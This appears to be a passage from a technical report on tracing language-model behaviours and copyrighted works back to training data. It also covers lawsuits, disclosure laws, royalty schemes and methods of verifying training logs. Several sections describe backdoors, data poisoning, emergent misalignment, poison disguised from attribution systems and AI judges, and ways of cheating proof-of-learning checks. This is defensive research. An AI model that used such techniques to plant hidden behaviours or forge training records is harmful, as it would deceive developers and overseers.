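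If the copy makes the same mistake with at least as much confidence, the forgotten cluster wasn't needed for the attack, so the system discards it. It then divides the remaining examples and repeats the test until it can't discard any more. In the four attacks that Shan and colleagues analysed in detail, this took at most four rounds.

Across attacks on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples the system flagged were poisoned, and it flagged at least 96.8% of all poisoned examples. An influence function scored below 69% on both measures for one attack on CIFAR-10. The researchers attribute its low scores to poisoned examples working as a group, with each contributing little.

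These results came from attacks that used far more poison than Souly and colleagues did. In one CIFAR-10 test, 10% of the images were poisoned. The system's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 25 of the 45,000 clean images (0.055%). At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 27,000 of the 49 million sequences in the hypothetical model's interval while looking for two or three planted ones. It would also need a new way to test each cluster, because a language model's insecure code isn't a single wrong label.

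### Tracing emergent misalignment

More recent work traces emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained on bad career advice may also give dangerous medical advice. Researchers know which dataset caused the change, so they can test whether attribution identifies the examples in it that contributed most.

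Quirke and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Jaburi and colleagues traced emergent misalignment to training examples and reduced it by removing those examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the fine-tuned model's answers to 44 test questions were misaligned. For each question, an AI judge rated ten answers, and an influence function estimated how much each training example contributed to the worse ones.

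Removing the most influential 20% of examples and retraining lowered the rate to about 40%. Removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%, while removing a random 20% barely changed it. Paulo and colleagues repeated each experiment with 12 combinations of starting parameters and data order, so one unusual run is unlikely to explain these differences. Removing the examples that a separate classifier scored as most harmful made no significant difference.

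These results help identify which examples matter, but they also suggest that the behaviour is hard to remove. Without the top fifth of examples, the model still gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time. Training on a random 5% of the data produced roughly the full effect, so many examples could substitute for one another.

The rankings also depended on the model. Scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 between different seeds of the same model. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. All the models became misaligned when trained on the same data, so a developer could use a smaller model to check whether a dataset is dangerous, but it may be unreliable for identifying which examples are responsible.

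### Searching for a trait instead of an answer

An influence function needs a query, and unrelated content in the query can lead the search to the wrong training examples. If a model answers a question about revenge by recommending a weapon and mentioning privacy law, the search may return harmless legal documents instead of the data behind the weapon recommendation.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by searching for the trait behind the answer. The method represents a trait such as "evil" as a vector v, a direction in the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text). The influence formula uses the gradient of v · a, where a is the vector of activations at one layer, instead of the gradient of the loss on an answer. The score estimates how much a training example strengthens the trait.

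They also tested two shortcuts that don't require gradients:

```
vector filter         = v · a(training answer)
projection difference = v · [ a(training answer) − a(model's own answer) ]
```

Suppose v is (1, 0), a training answer has activations (3, 2), and the model's own answer to the same prompt has activations (2.5, 1). The vector filter gives 3, but the projection difference gives only 0.5 because the model already answers similarly. In a second example, the training answer has activations (2, 1) and the model's own answer has (0, 1), so both methods give 2. The vector filter therefore ranks the first example higher, although the second would probably change the model more.

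Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. They removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained. Concept Influence separated the bad examples from the harmless ones better than ordinary influence functions did on every dataset. The shortcuts did well when the bad examples resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on a dataset of mathematical mistakes.

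| Method | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The first two times exclude estimating the curvature. At these speeds, ranking 49 million examples would take about a month with the vector filter and nearly two years with Concept Influence, though many machines could share the work. An investigator could use the vector filter to make a shortlist and then apply Concept Influence to it, but this might miss examples that look unrelated to the trait.

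The vector filter also worked on unpoisoned data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on human-written conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

### An unplanned behaviour traced to its sources

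Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces an unintended behaviour in OLMo 2 7B. The model refused certain harmful requests after fine-tuning, but after the next stage it complied with them if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. That stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer one over the other. The model's developers had published checkpoints from before and after DPO, so comparing the two was enough to identify the responsible stage.

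The researchers compared the model's activations for a refusal and a harmful answer, then ranked pairs of training answers by how similar their difference in activations was. They removed the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 pairs and repeated the DPO stage, which reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for an AI judge, not counting the work of preparing the comparison.

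Many of the highest-ranked pairs appeared to have the wrong answer marked as preferred. Swapping the labels reduced the behaviour by 78%, more than removing the pairs did. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) tested three numbers of pairs and notes that swapping worked better than removal only with the largest number.

Twenty language models had written the answers. Removing the data from the four most problematic models reduced the behaviour by 84%, the largest reduction in the study. This experiment may have removed much more data than the others, so it doesn't prove that sources are a better guide than scores. It was possible only because the dataset's records identified which model wrote each answer.

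### When removing the top examples proves little

Scores for single examples can miss documents that cause a behaviour as a group. Suppose someone plants 500 documents and 250 are enough to produce the behaviour. Removing any one leaves 499, so each document has almost no leave-one-out influence, even though together they cause the behaviour.

The same problem can make a retraining test misleading. If an investigator finds and removes only 200 of the 500 documents, the remaining 300 are still enough to cause the behaviour, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the 200 were harmless. Most attribution methods don't help, because they only add up the scores of single examples.

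Adding the 200 documents to a clean model's data might also fail if 200 are too few, though repeating them could help. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, training on 1% of the bad advice had little effect, but repeating the most influential 1% until the run had its usual number of updates produced most of the misalignment. Repeating the least influential 1% produced almost none.

A behaviour that develops gradually does not begin in a single training interval. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on 6,000 examples with different shares of incorrect answers. Misaligned answers appeared when somewhere between 25% and 75% of the data was incorrect, but an internal feature associated with misalignment was already active at 5%. Testing checkpoints for such a feature could reveal a change before it affects the answers, but the investigator has to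 know which feature to look for.

The cause may also be spread across too many training examples to remove. *Correct, Don't Delete* cites a 2026 experiment in which removing the top 10% of documents generally failed. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a similar failure when student models learned from their own answers under a misaligned teacher's guidance. An AI judge discarded visibly misaligned answers before each update, keeping 80 to 85% of all answers. After training, the Llama student's misalignment rate was 39.6% with this filter and 39.3% without it.

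The developer may be able to repair a model without finding the cause. In the persona study, 35 steps of fine-tuning on correct health advice left only 0.5% of answers misaligned. The developer should keep the unrepaired model, because the repaired one may no longer show the behaviour the investigator needs to trace.

### Poison made to look harmless

Most tests of attribution use data that nobody has tried to disguise. Shan and colleagues, however, tested four ways of hiding poisoned data from their system, and the most effective reduced its accuracy by less than 4%. But an attack designed for a language model could exploit weaknesses that those tests on classifiers didn't cover.

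Searching the training data for the trigger or the unwanted output may find nothing. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) poisoned less than 0.005% of the training tokens to make language models learn a secret that never appeared in the data. Searching a text index for that secret would return no matches.

Reading every example may not help either. Draganov and colleagues told an AI judge which opinion the data promoted and how they had planted it. The judge checked each example three times, and they removed any that it flagged even once. The remaining data still changed the opinions of several kinds of model, and so did a version in which another model had paraphrased every answer. As with subliminal learning, a record of which model and prompt generated the data may be more useful than the text.

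### Finding out who planted it

An influence score can be evidence that a file caused a behaviour, but it doesn't show who wrote the file or how it entered the corpus. Shan and colleagues rely on provenance records for this information, and stress that a tracing system must make very few false accusations.

The crawl time matters because web pages and their owners change. Suppose someone adds a malicious paragraph to a Wikipedia article and an editor removes it an hour later. If a crawler visited during that hour, the paragraph may be in the corpus even though the live article looks normal. With the page's address and crawl time, the investigator can find the version the crawler copied in the article's public history and see which account made the edit. For other websites, the investigator can use the crawl time to find out who owned the domain then and which server logs to request, if they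 still exist.

Attackers can plant text on ordinary sites as well as famous ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier research largely used established sources such as Wikipedia, which don't represent the scale and variety of web data. If planted text is spread over hundreds of ordinary sites, grouping documents by web address won't reveal the connection, but grouping them by crawl date, near-duplicate text or the account that posted them still may.

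Deduplication can also lead the investigator to the wrong person if the corpus kept a scraper's copy of a planted page instead of the original. The crawl times in the duplicate cluster's record would show which copy the crawler found first, but a crawler can visit a copy before the original.

Sometimes poisoned text enters the data after the web page is crawled. If the raw page is clean but the extracted text contains an extra paragraph, someone or something added it inside the developer's pipeline. Hashes from each stage narrow down where this happened, and access logs may show who could have done it. For purchased or hand-written data, the equivalent records are the supplier, the worker's account and the time of delivery.

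More than one attacker may also be involved. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks by different people at different stages of training, since each stage can draw on different untrusted sources. An investigator who finds one planted dataset should therefore check whether removing it eliminates the behaviour before ending the search.

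When many organisations train a model together, the investigator may need to identify only which one the poisoning came from. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for this. That contributor could be an honest organisation that collected someone else's poisoned data, in which case the investigator could trace the data further only with that organisation's own lineage records.

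## Copyright claims

A novelist who claims a company copied her book doesn't have to show that the book changed the model's behaviour. Copyright protects her text, so copying it can infringe her rights even if the model would be the same without it. It also rarely matters which copy the company used, because a scraped copy still contains her text.

In the United States, a person who sues an AI company for copyright infringement has to show that she owns the work and that the company copied it. The company usually answers that its copying was fair use, a defence for which judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. In practice, the two sides argue about four things, which need different records.

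| Point in dispute | Most useful records | Would influence scores help? |
|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired the work | Download logs, page addresses, crawl times, licences | No |
| Whether it copied the work into training data | Retained corpus with a text index, order log | No |
| Whether the model holds or outputs the work | The model itself, logs of its answers | A little |
| Whether the copying did harm | Sales, web traffic, licensing deals | Possibly |

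Most major cases so far have depended on how the works were acquired and whether they were in the training data. None of the rulings and settlements below depended on measuring a work's influence on the model.

### How the company acquired the work

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training the Claude models on books was fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated books wasn't. Anthropic had downloaded about 7 million copies, mostly from two pirate collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). It later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the downloads, the largest settlement so far.

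The parties to the Anthropic settlement drew up a list of about 482,000 works to decide whom to pay. A book qualified if it was in the downloaded files, had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and its owner had registered the copyright in time. The number of qualifying works was only about 7% of the number of copies Anthropic had downloaded, partly because of duplicates and missing registrations. The settlement comes to about $3,100 per work before legal fees, whether or not Anthropic trained a model on the book. A catalogue of the downloads and the register of copyrights were enough to make the list.

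Copyright claimants sometimes need the training text itself as well as a catalogue of it. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, some of which appear inside books. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026) summarises a September 2025 order that gave Anthropic three days to hand over the raw text, extracted text and metadata of its LibGen and PiLiMi datasets. The publishers can identify a songbook from its metadata, but they need the text to find a lyric quoted in a novel.

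OpenAI no longer has its equivalent files. According to Class Plaintiffs (2025), the authors suing the company in New York, in the summer of 2022 it deleted everything it had downloaded from LibGen, including two training datasets, Books1 and Books2. OpenAI says these are the only training datasets it has ever deleted. It first said it deleted them because it had stopped using them, then withdrew that explanation and claimed that its reasons were confidential legal advice.

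In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had given up its right to keep lawyers' messages about the deletion secret. OpenAI challenged the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reports that Judge Sidney Stein thought the messages might still be protected but called the company's change of position "not a good look".

ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog about AI copyright cases, points out that Alsup faulted Anthropic for keeping its pirated datasets, while OpenAI faces legal trouble for deleting its own. A developer could delete the books but keep a catalogue of their titles, sources, download dates and content hashes. That catalogue would have been enough to produce a list like the one in *Bartz*, but not to find lyrics inside books. Once a lawsuit is likely, the developer also has to preserve the evidence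 it still has.

A dataset's licence can be as important a record as its download log. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, reports that OpenAI obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, which contains more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007. The user licence allowed only non-commercial education, research and technology development in linguistics. Records that kept the articles but not the licence would lack the most useful evidence about them.

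Crawl dates matter too. OpenAI argues that publishers implicitly allowed ChatGPT's browsing tool to copy their pages until they blocked it in robots.txt. The Times imposed a hard block in April 2024, about a year after OpenAI announced the tool. If the court accepts OpenAI's argument, whether a copy needed explicit permission will depend on when it was made.

Courts have not settled whether using pirated books lawfully can excuse downloading them. According to Copyhype (2026), a judge refused in July to let authors suing Meta take that question to an appeals court early.

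### Whether the work is in the training data

In the New York case, news publishers say OpenAI and Microsoft copied their articles without permission. PPC Land reports that the publishers have listed more than 10.8 million works, including 6,030,928 from the Times. OpenAI says the publishers' experts found only 6.3 million of these in training data, leaving 4.5 million with no evidence of copying.

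At this scale, the two sides need a rule for deciding whether a stored text is a copy of an article. The Times and the Daily News group require the stored text to contain at least 80% of the article's three-word sequences and to share a 16-word sequence with it. They first remove quotations, which they may not own. They ask the judge to rule only on articles that meet both requirements and would leave the rest to a jury.

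The two tests can give different results for the same article. A 500-word article has 498 three-word sequences. Changing one word breaks up to three of them, so changing 33 evenly spaced words would leave 399 intact, just over 80%. But the unchanged stretches would average under 14 words, so the article would fail the 16-word test. The 16-word requirement makes a match less likely to come from scattered common phrases, but it also misses some edited copies.

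The 80% test also measures only how much of the article is in the stored text, so it suits web pages better than Jaccard similarity does. If a scraper put the whole article into a page with 1,500 other words, about 100% of the article's sequences would be present, but the Jaccard similarity would be only about 0.25.

A match shows that the article is in a dataset, but proving that a particular training run used it requires an order log. The publishers may not need the log, because they count acquisition and training as separate acts of copying. It could matter if a company argued that it had collected a work but never trained on it.

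### The dispute over OpenAI's search tools

The publishers spent much of the case trying to search OpenAI's data. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI said it did "not currently have tools to search [the training datasets] efficiently". The court ordered a "sandbox", a tightly controlled room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the data on OpenAI's laptops.

News Plaintiffs (2026), in their request for sanctions against OpenAI, complain of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. In November 2024, they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI replies in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the publishers had asked for a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive. OpenAI says they lost no actual data and only had to run their searches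 again.

In April 2026, the publishers questioned Vincent Monaco, OpenAI's designated witness, for a second time. The court had ordered the second session after finding him poorly prepared for the first. The publishers say his testimony showed that OpenAI had been able to search its data all along, and had already done so for an internal effort called Project Giraffe.

By their account, Project Giraffe's staff built tools to find the publishers' text in the training data. They kept only the Times passages that a model was likely to repeat. OpenAI then used this work in a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted text. By June 2023, the staff had also collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations, with personal details removed.

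In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for concealing these tools and deleting billions of conversations. They want the court to find that the conversations would have shown ChatGPT reproducing their work on a large scale, and to order OpenAI to pay some of their costs.

In August, OpenAI called the publishers' request for sanctions an "end run around proving their case" and described its production of evidence as one of the largest in American litigation, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that the company also argued the publishers were complaining about routine practices. The request was still pending on 4 September, when both sides asked Judge Stein to decide the main questions without a trial.

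Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, because the public version of Monaco's testimony is heavily redacted. A tool that looks for a prepared set of passages may not be able to search for millions of articles. OpenAI told the court in February 2026 that Project Giraffe's analysis answered a different question from the publishers', but conceded that the two were closely related.

The technical obstacle was smaller than the dispute suggests, since OLMoTrace searches trillions of tokens in seconds once someone has built the index. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI in a high-stakes* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the Times has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies, including a separate one against Perplexity. This is over fifty times the estimated yearly cost of storing full records for the hypothetical trillion-parameter model.

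### Whether the model holds or outputs the work

A German court has ruled that a model can contain a copy of a copyrighted work. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced them in response to simple prompts. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics were present in the models' parameters, and that both this memorisation and the output infringed copyright. The court found that Germany's exception for text and data mining did not apply. The judgment was open to appeal.

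The court compared the original lyrics with the model's answers and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were so long and the answers so similar to them. It didn't need to know which web page the model had learned a song from, or at which training step. Showing this similarity is much easier for a claimant than proving a page's influence, because a popular lyric appears on many pages and any one of them may have had almost no influence on the model.

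A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. It held that the parameters of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, weren't an infringing copy because they didn't store the photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training itself, for lack of evidence that it took place in the United Kingdom. An execution log that gives the location of the machines could establish where the training took place.

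In New York, the evidence about output comes mostly from users' conversations. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says the company's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions of the publishers' works in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, a rate of 0.00012%. The publishers' experts got rates in the same range or lower. At 0.00012%, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 reproductions.

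The publishers dispute the sample, saying OpenAI replaced more than 1.7 million of the chosen conversations because of deletions and a processing error. That alone is unlikely to have changed the overall rate of reproductions much, since the missing conversations would have to contain them about twelve times as often as the rest to double it. The billions of conversations deleted before sampling are a more serious gap, because nobody can check whether they were similar to those that remained.

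Conversations logged after OpenAI introduced its filter show what users received, which may be less than the model could produce. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to hand over 88 million logs from before the filter. For each answer, the log should also show whether ChatGPT had looked up the article on the web, since text copied from a search result is not evidence of what the model learned in training.

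Experts can also try to extract the works directly.

| Test, as OpenAI describes it | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: prompts about 710 random works, over 68,000 answers | No reproductions |
| OpenAI: over 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 works | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Publishers: over 250 million prompts, some to non-public models | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of works, with under 4.4% of each on average |

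These results suggest that the models have memorized little of most articles, at least in a form that prompting can extract. But 2.6% of a collection with six million Times articles could still include more than 150,000 of them. An average can also hide a few articles that the model has memorized almost completely, and those would support the strongest individual claims.

### Whether the copying did harm

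Disputes about harm rely on business records. OpenAI's economist found that using ChatGPT had no effect on visits to the publishers' sites. The publishers point to Microsoft figures showing that users clicked on the publishers' links less often in its Copilot chatbot than in ordinary Bing searches. The size of the drop is redacted.

Both sides also argue about market dilution, the idea that a model can damage the market for a kind of work by flooding it with competing text, even without copying any passage. The argument comes from Judge Vince Chhabria's 2025 ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which Meta won because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of such harm.

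Measuring influence could help assess copyright claims. The Authors Guild (2026) and other authors argue that OpenAI's models can displace human writers "precisely because it exploited their works". This claim concerns what the models would be like without the books. The Guild's account of its case supports it with market trends and remarks by an OpenAI employee. An experimenter could test it more directly by training smaller models with and without the books and asking readers to compare the models' novels.

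The removal would have to cover the whole group of authors. Removing one novelist's books would probably make no visible difference, because the model could learn the same skills from thousands of other novels. OpenAI could use that result to argue that no single author had caused any harm, even if the model couldn't write a decent novel once all the authors' books were removed.

A ruling on fair use may come soon. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the question was still before Judge Stein on 11 November, five days after he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

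### What developers have to disclose

Most authors can't afford a lawsuit to find out whether a company used their work. New laws require developers to publish some information about their training data, but much less than an author would need.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission released a template for it in July 2025. Developers must name their large public datasets, describe other sources such as licensed and synthetic data, and list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of text they took from each. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce the requirement from August 2026.

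A large newspaper could learn from such a summary that a developer had crawled its site, but the owner of a small bicycle forum probably couldn't. Neither could tell which pages the developer kept. A novelist might recognise the name of a pirated dataset, but would still have to find out whether her book was in it.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a general description of their datasets, including the sources, whether the data contains copyrighted material, whether they bought or licensed it, and when they collected it. They don't have to list individual works. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it would reveal trade secrets.

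Another California bill, AB 412, would let copyright owners ask a developer whether it had used their registered works. The state Assembly passed it in 2025, but its author then postponed further votes until 2026. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that no machine-readable list of registered works exists. The Copyright Office's records give details such as titles and owners, but a developer can't use them to find which of billions of web pages contain registered text.

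The bill's supporters reply that owners would identify their own works, so the developer would only have to look for those. This is a good answer for exact or lightly edited text. A developer can search for one novel without a list of every registered work, and the New York publishers' experts ran such comparisons for millions of articles. But the owner has to supply the text or a fingerprint of it, since a title alone may match thousands of pages. A small company that built its model on someone else's might also have no corpus to search.

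### Paying owners by contribution

Some researchers want to pay owners according to how much their work contributed to what a model produces. Wang, Deng and colleagues proposed this in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024). They use the Shapley value, the rule behind In-Run Data Shapley, with owners in place of training examples. A group's value is how much more likely the output becomes when the model trains on that group's works:

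```
value of a group = log-likelihood of the output with the group's works
                   − log-likelihood without any owner's works
owner's royalty share = owner's Shapley value / sum of all Shapley values
```

Suppose Ana and Ben write similar crime novels and Carla writes cookery books. A model writes a mystery set in a restaurant, and the groups have these values:

| Works in the training data | Value |
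|---|---|
| Ana only | 6 |
| Ben only | 6 |
| Carla only | 3 |
| Ana and Ben | 8 |
| Ana and Carla | 9 |
| Ben and Carla | 9 |
| All three | 11 |

Carla always adds 3. Ana adds 6 if Ben's books aren't there yet and 2 if they are, so her average over all possible orders is 4, and so is Ben's. The three numbers add up to 11, the value of the whole group. A royalty of $77 would give Ana and Ben $28 each and Carla $21.

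Leave-one-out influence gives a different split. Removing Ana's books lowers the value only from 11 to 9, because Ben's partly replace them, so her influence is 2. Ben's is also 2, and Carla's is 3. Dividing the $77 in proportion to these numbers would pay Ana and Ben $22 each and Carla $33. Even if MAGIC estimated influence without error, payments based on its estimates would give Carla over 50% more than the Shapley rule does.

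Computing exact Shapley values requires training a model for every combination of owner groups. Ten groups can form 1,024 combinations. If each group supplied an equal share of the training data for the cheaper, $8.4 million version of the hypothetical run, training all the models would cost about $4.3 billion. Sampling a few of the orders in which the groups could be added would reduce the cost but still take many training runs. In-Run Data Shapley avoids these extra runs, but it measures influence during training, before the outputs that earn royalties exist.

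Royalties also require the ratios between authors' scores to be right, which LDS doesn't test. If three authors' true contributions are 5, 3 and 2, a royalty of $100 should pay them $50, $30 and $20. Scores of 90, 6 and 4 would rank the authors correctly, but royalties based on them would be $90, $6 and $4. Multiplying every score by the same number wouldn't change the authors' shares.

Paying for many outputs at once would reduce the error. If the error on one output is typically as large as an author's true share, and the errors are independent, averaging over 10,000 outputs would reduce it to about 1% of that share.

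Systematic errors wouldn't shrink. A method that favours long passages, as unscaled gradient scores do, might overpay their authors every time. A method that uses only the final parameters might assign the smallest payments to the books the model fits best, because their gradients tend to be small by the end of training.

Nobody has shown that current methods are accurate enough to calculate individual royalties from a large pretrained model. Lee and colleagues couldn't distinguish even MAGIC's scores from chance over full pretraining runs, and the scores changed almost completely with the seed or settings. An author's royalties could therefore depend on the random order of the training data.

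Payments to large groups are more realistic. A developer could train smaller models, each without one publisher's archive or one whole category such as news or fiction, and divide part of the royalties according to the results. It would also have to decide how to treat works that make the model worse, because charging their authors would be unreasonable and paying them nothing would change everyone else's share.

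Any scheme would also need good lineage records to prevent fraud. If a scraper publishes an exact copy of a book, the Shapley rule splits the book's value equally between the two copies. With three scraped copies, the author would receive a quarter. A developer that records clusters of near-copies could treat each cluster as one work, but someone would still have to decide who owns it.

Payments today are not based on these calculations. The *Bartz* settlement allots roughly the same amount to every listed work, and O'Brien and Noveck report that licensing deals typically pay news organisations a fee for training on their feeds or archives.

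## Showing that the records are true

The developer keeps all of these records and may gain from changing them. A developer that trained on a pirated novel could remove the book from its corpus and order log before a court asks for them. A developer that wants to avoid retraining could erase a page's entry from the log and claim it never trained on that page. Outsiders can't tell from the log alone that a line is missing, so they need a way to check it without trusting the developer.

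### Committing to the data in advance

A developer can commit to its data by publishing a hash of it before training. Changing the data later would change the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same one. But with a single hash for the whole corpus, checking one document would require all the others. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing documents in pairs. For four documents, A to D, and a hash function H:

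```
a = H(A)     b = H(B)     c = H(C)     d = H(D)
ab = H(a, b)              cd = H(c, d)
root = H(ab, cd)
```

The developer publishes only the 32-byte root. If C's author later wants proof that C was in the corpus, the developer sends the author d and ab. The author hashes C, combines the result with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, C was in the corpus, and the author hasn't seen any of the other documents. Someone who guessed the text of D could still test the guess against d, so the developer should add secret random bytes to each document before hashing it.

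Proving that a document is in a tree of n documents takes log₂(n) hashes, according to *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026). The hypothetical trillion-parameter run has 4.9 billion sequences, so each proof would need 33 hashes, or about a kilobyte. A developer that later deletes a document can keep its hash in the tree so that the other proofs still work.

The developer can commit to the rest of the run in a similar way. In *OVIG* (2026), the company publishes the roots of the dataset and the starting model before training, and checkers can then work out which batch belongs to each step. During training, the developer can publish a chain of hashes:

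```
entry t = H(entry t−1, batch, settings, parameters after step t)
```

Changing an old entry would change every later one. The developer has to publish the entries somewhere it can't edit, such as a public ledger.

A commitment shows that a record hasn't changed, but the record may have been false from the start. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) includes each example's source and licence in its hash, which would not stop a developer from recording the wrong licence. The developer may also have left data out. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a developer could train on privately scraped data before training on the declared data. Every document in the log would then have a valid proof, but nobody would know that the scraped data was missing.

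### Repeating parts of the run

Someone has to repeat some of the training to check whether the logged data produced the model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to do this, designed mainly to settle disputes over who trained a model. The developer saves checkpoints of the parameters at regular intervals, along with the settings, a list of the examples in each batch and hashes of those examples. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and accepts the result if its parameters are close enough to the saved ones.

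Repeating the whole training run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier repeats only the intervals in which the parameters changed most, where forged logs are most likely to have gaps. With 100 checkpoints, each interval of the hypothetical $170 million run would cost $1.7 million to repeat.

The verifier also tests whether the starting parameters look random, because a developer could otherwise start from a model that had already learned from undeclared data. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the test could detect that the parameters were no longer random after an average of seven training steps. If the developer started from an existing model, the verifier needs a proof for that model too.

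The verifier can't demand an exact match when it repeats the training, because different GPUs round differently. Jia and colleagues measured the resulting error on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating single steps gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run with the same data, order and starting parameters gave 0.96, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an independently trained one. PyTorch's deterministic settings lowered the whole-run error only to 0.57.

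A cheater can hide changes that fall within the verifier's tolerance. A verifier who accepts a 5% error in a step would probably miss a swap like Speck and Shepard's, which changed the batch gradient by about half that much.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much computing as honest training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included most of the method's inventors, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that it could take less. They concluded that nobody can yet choose the best tolerance, because there is no precise model of how hardware noise affects training. They also concluded that a provably secure version would require a better understanding of optimization. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists developing a version that resists forgery as an open problem.

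### Testing what the model has just learned

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, adapted the idea to the question of which data a developer used. They call a solution to this problem a proof-of-training-data. The developer gives the verifier its data, code and checkpoints, and must derive the random seed from the data itself:

```
seed = H( H(document 1), H(document 2), ..., H(document n), a number the developer chooses )
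```

The seed determines both the starting parameters and the data order. Changing one character in one document changes the seed, which gives a completely different order that no longer fits the saved checkpoints. This makes it very hard for a developer to invent a false dataset after training.

The verifier then tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the data listed just before it. The test compares the fall in the model's loss on the listed examples with the fall on held-out text, as Lesci and colleagues' later estimates do. It needs no retraining, and testing 1% of the data would take about 1.3% of the original run's compute.

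Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on web text, saved 18 checkpoints, and tried several ways of cheating.

| Cheating | How the verifier could detect it |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | The parameters jumped at the join, and later checkpoints had no memory of the earlier data |
| Blending checkpoints to disguise the jump | The blended checkpoints hadn't memorised the data listed for them |
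| Skipping some of the listed data | Too many listed examples showed little rise in memorisation |
| Adding unlisted data to one interval | The parameters moved unusually far, and repeating the interval gave different ones |

Unlisted data is the hardest to detect, because the verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. The experiment used large additions in one interval, either 5% extra code or 50% extra web text. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few intervals, so it can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. Souly and colleagues' backdoor, for example, needed only 250 documents.

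The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the data doesn't exist yet when the developer has to choose the seed. And the verifier sees the developer's data and parameters, which few developers would want to reveal. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests running the checks on a neutral computing cluster with no outside connection or permanent storage.

### Narrowing the tolerance

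If the verifier could reproduce the parameters exactly, it wouldn't have to allow for small differences that a cheater could exploit. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that achieved this across three types of NVIDIA GPU by recording how the developer's GPU rounded its results. Both sides calculate with extra digits and round after each layer, which removes most differences between GPUs.

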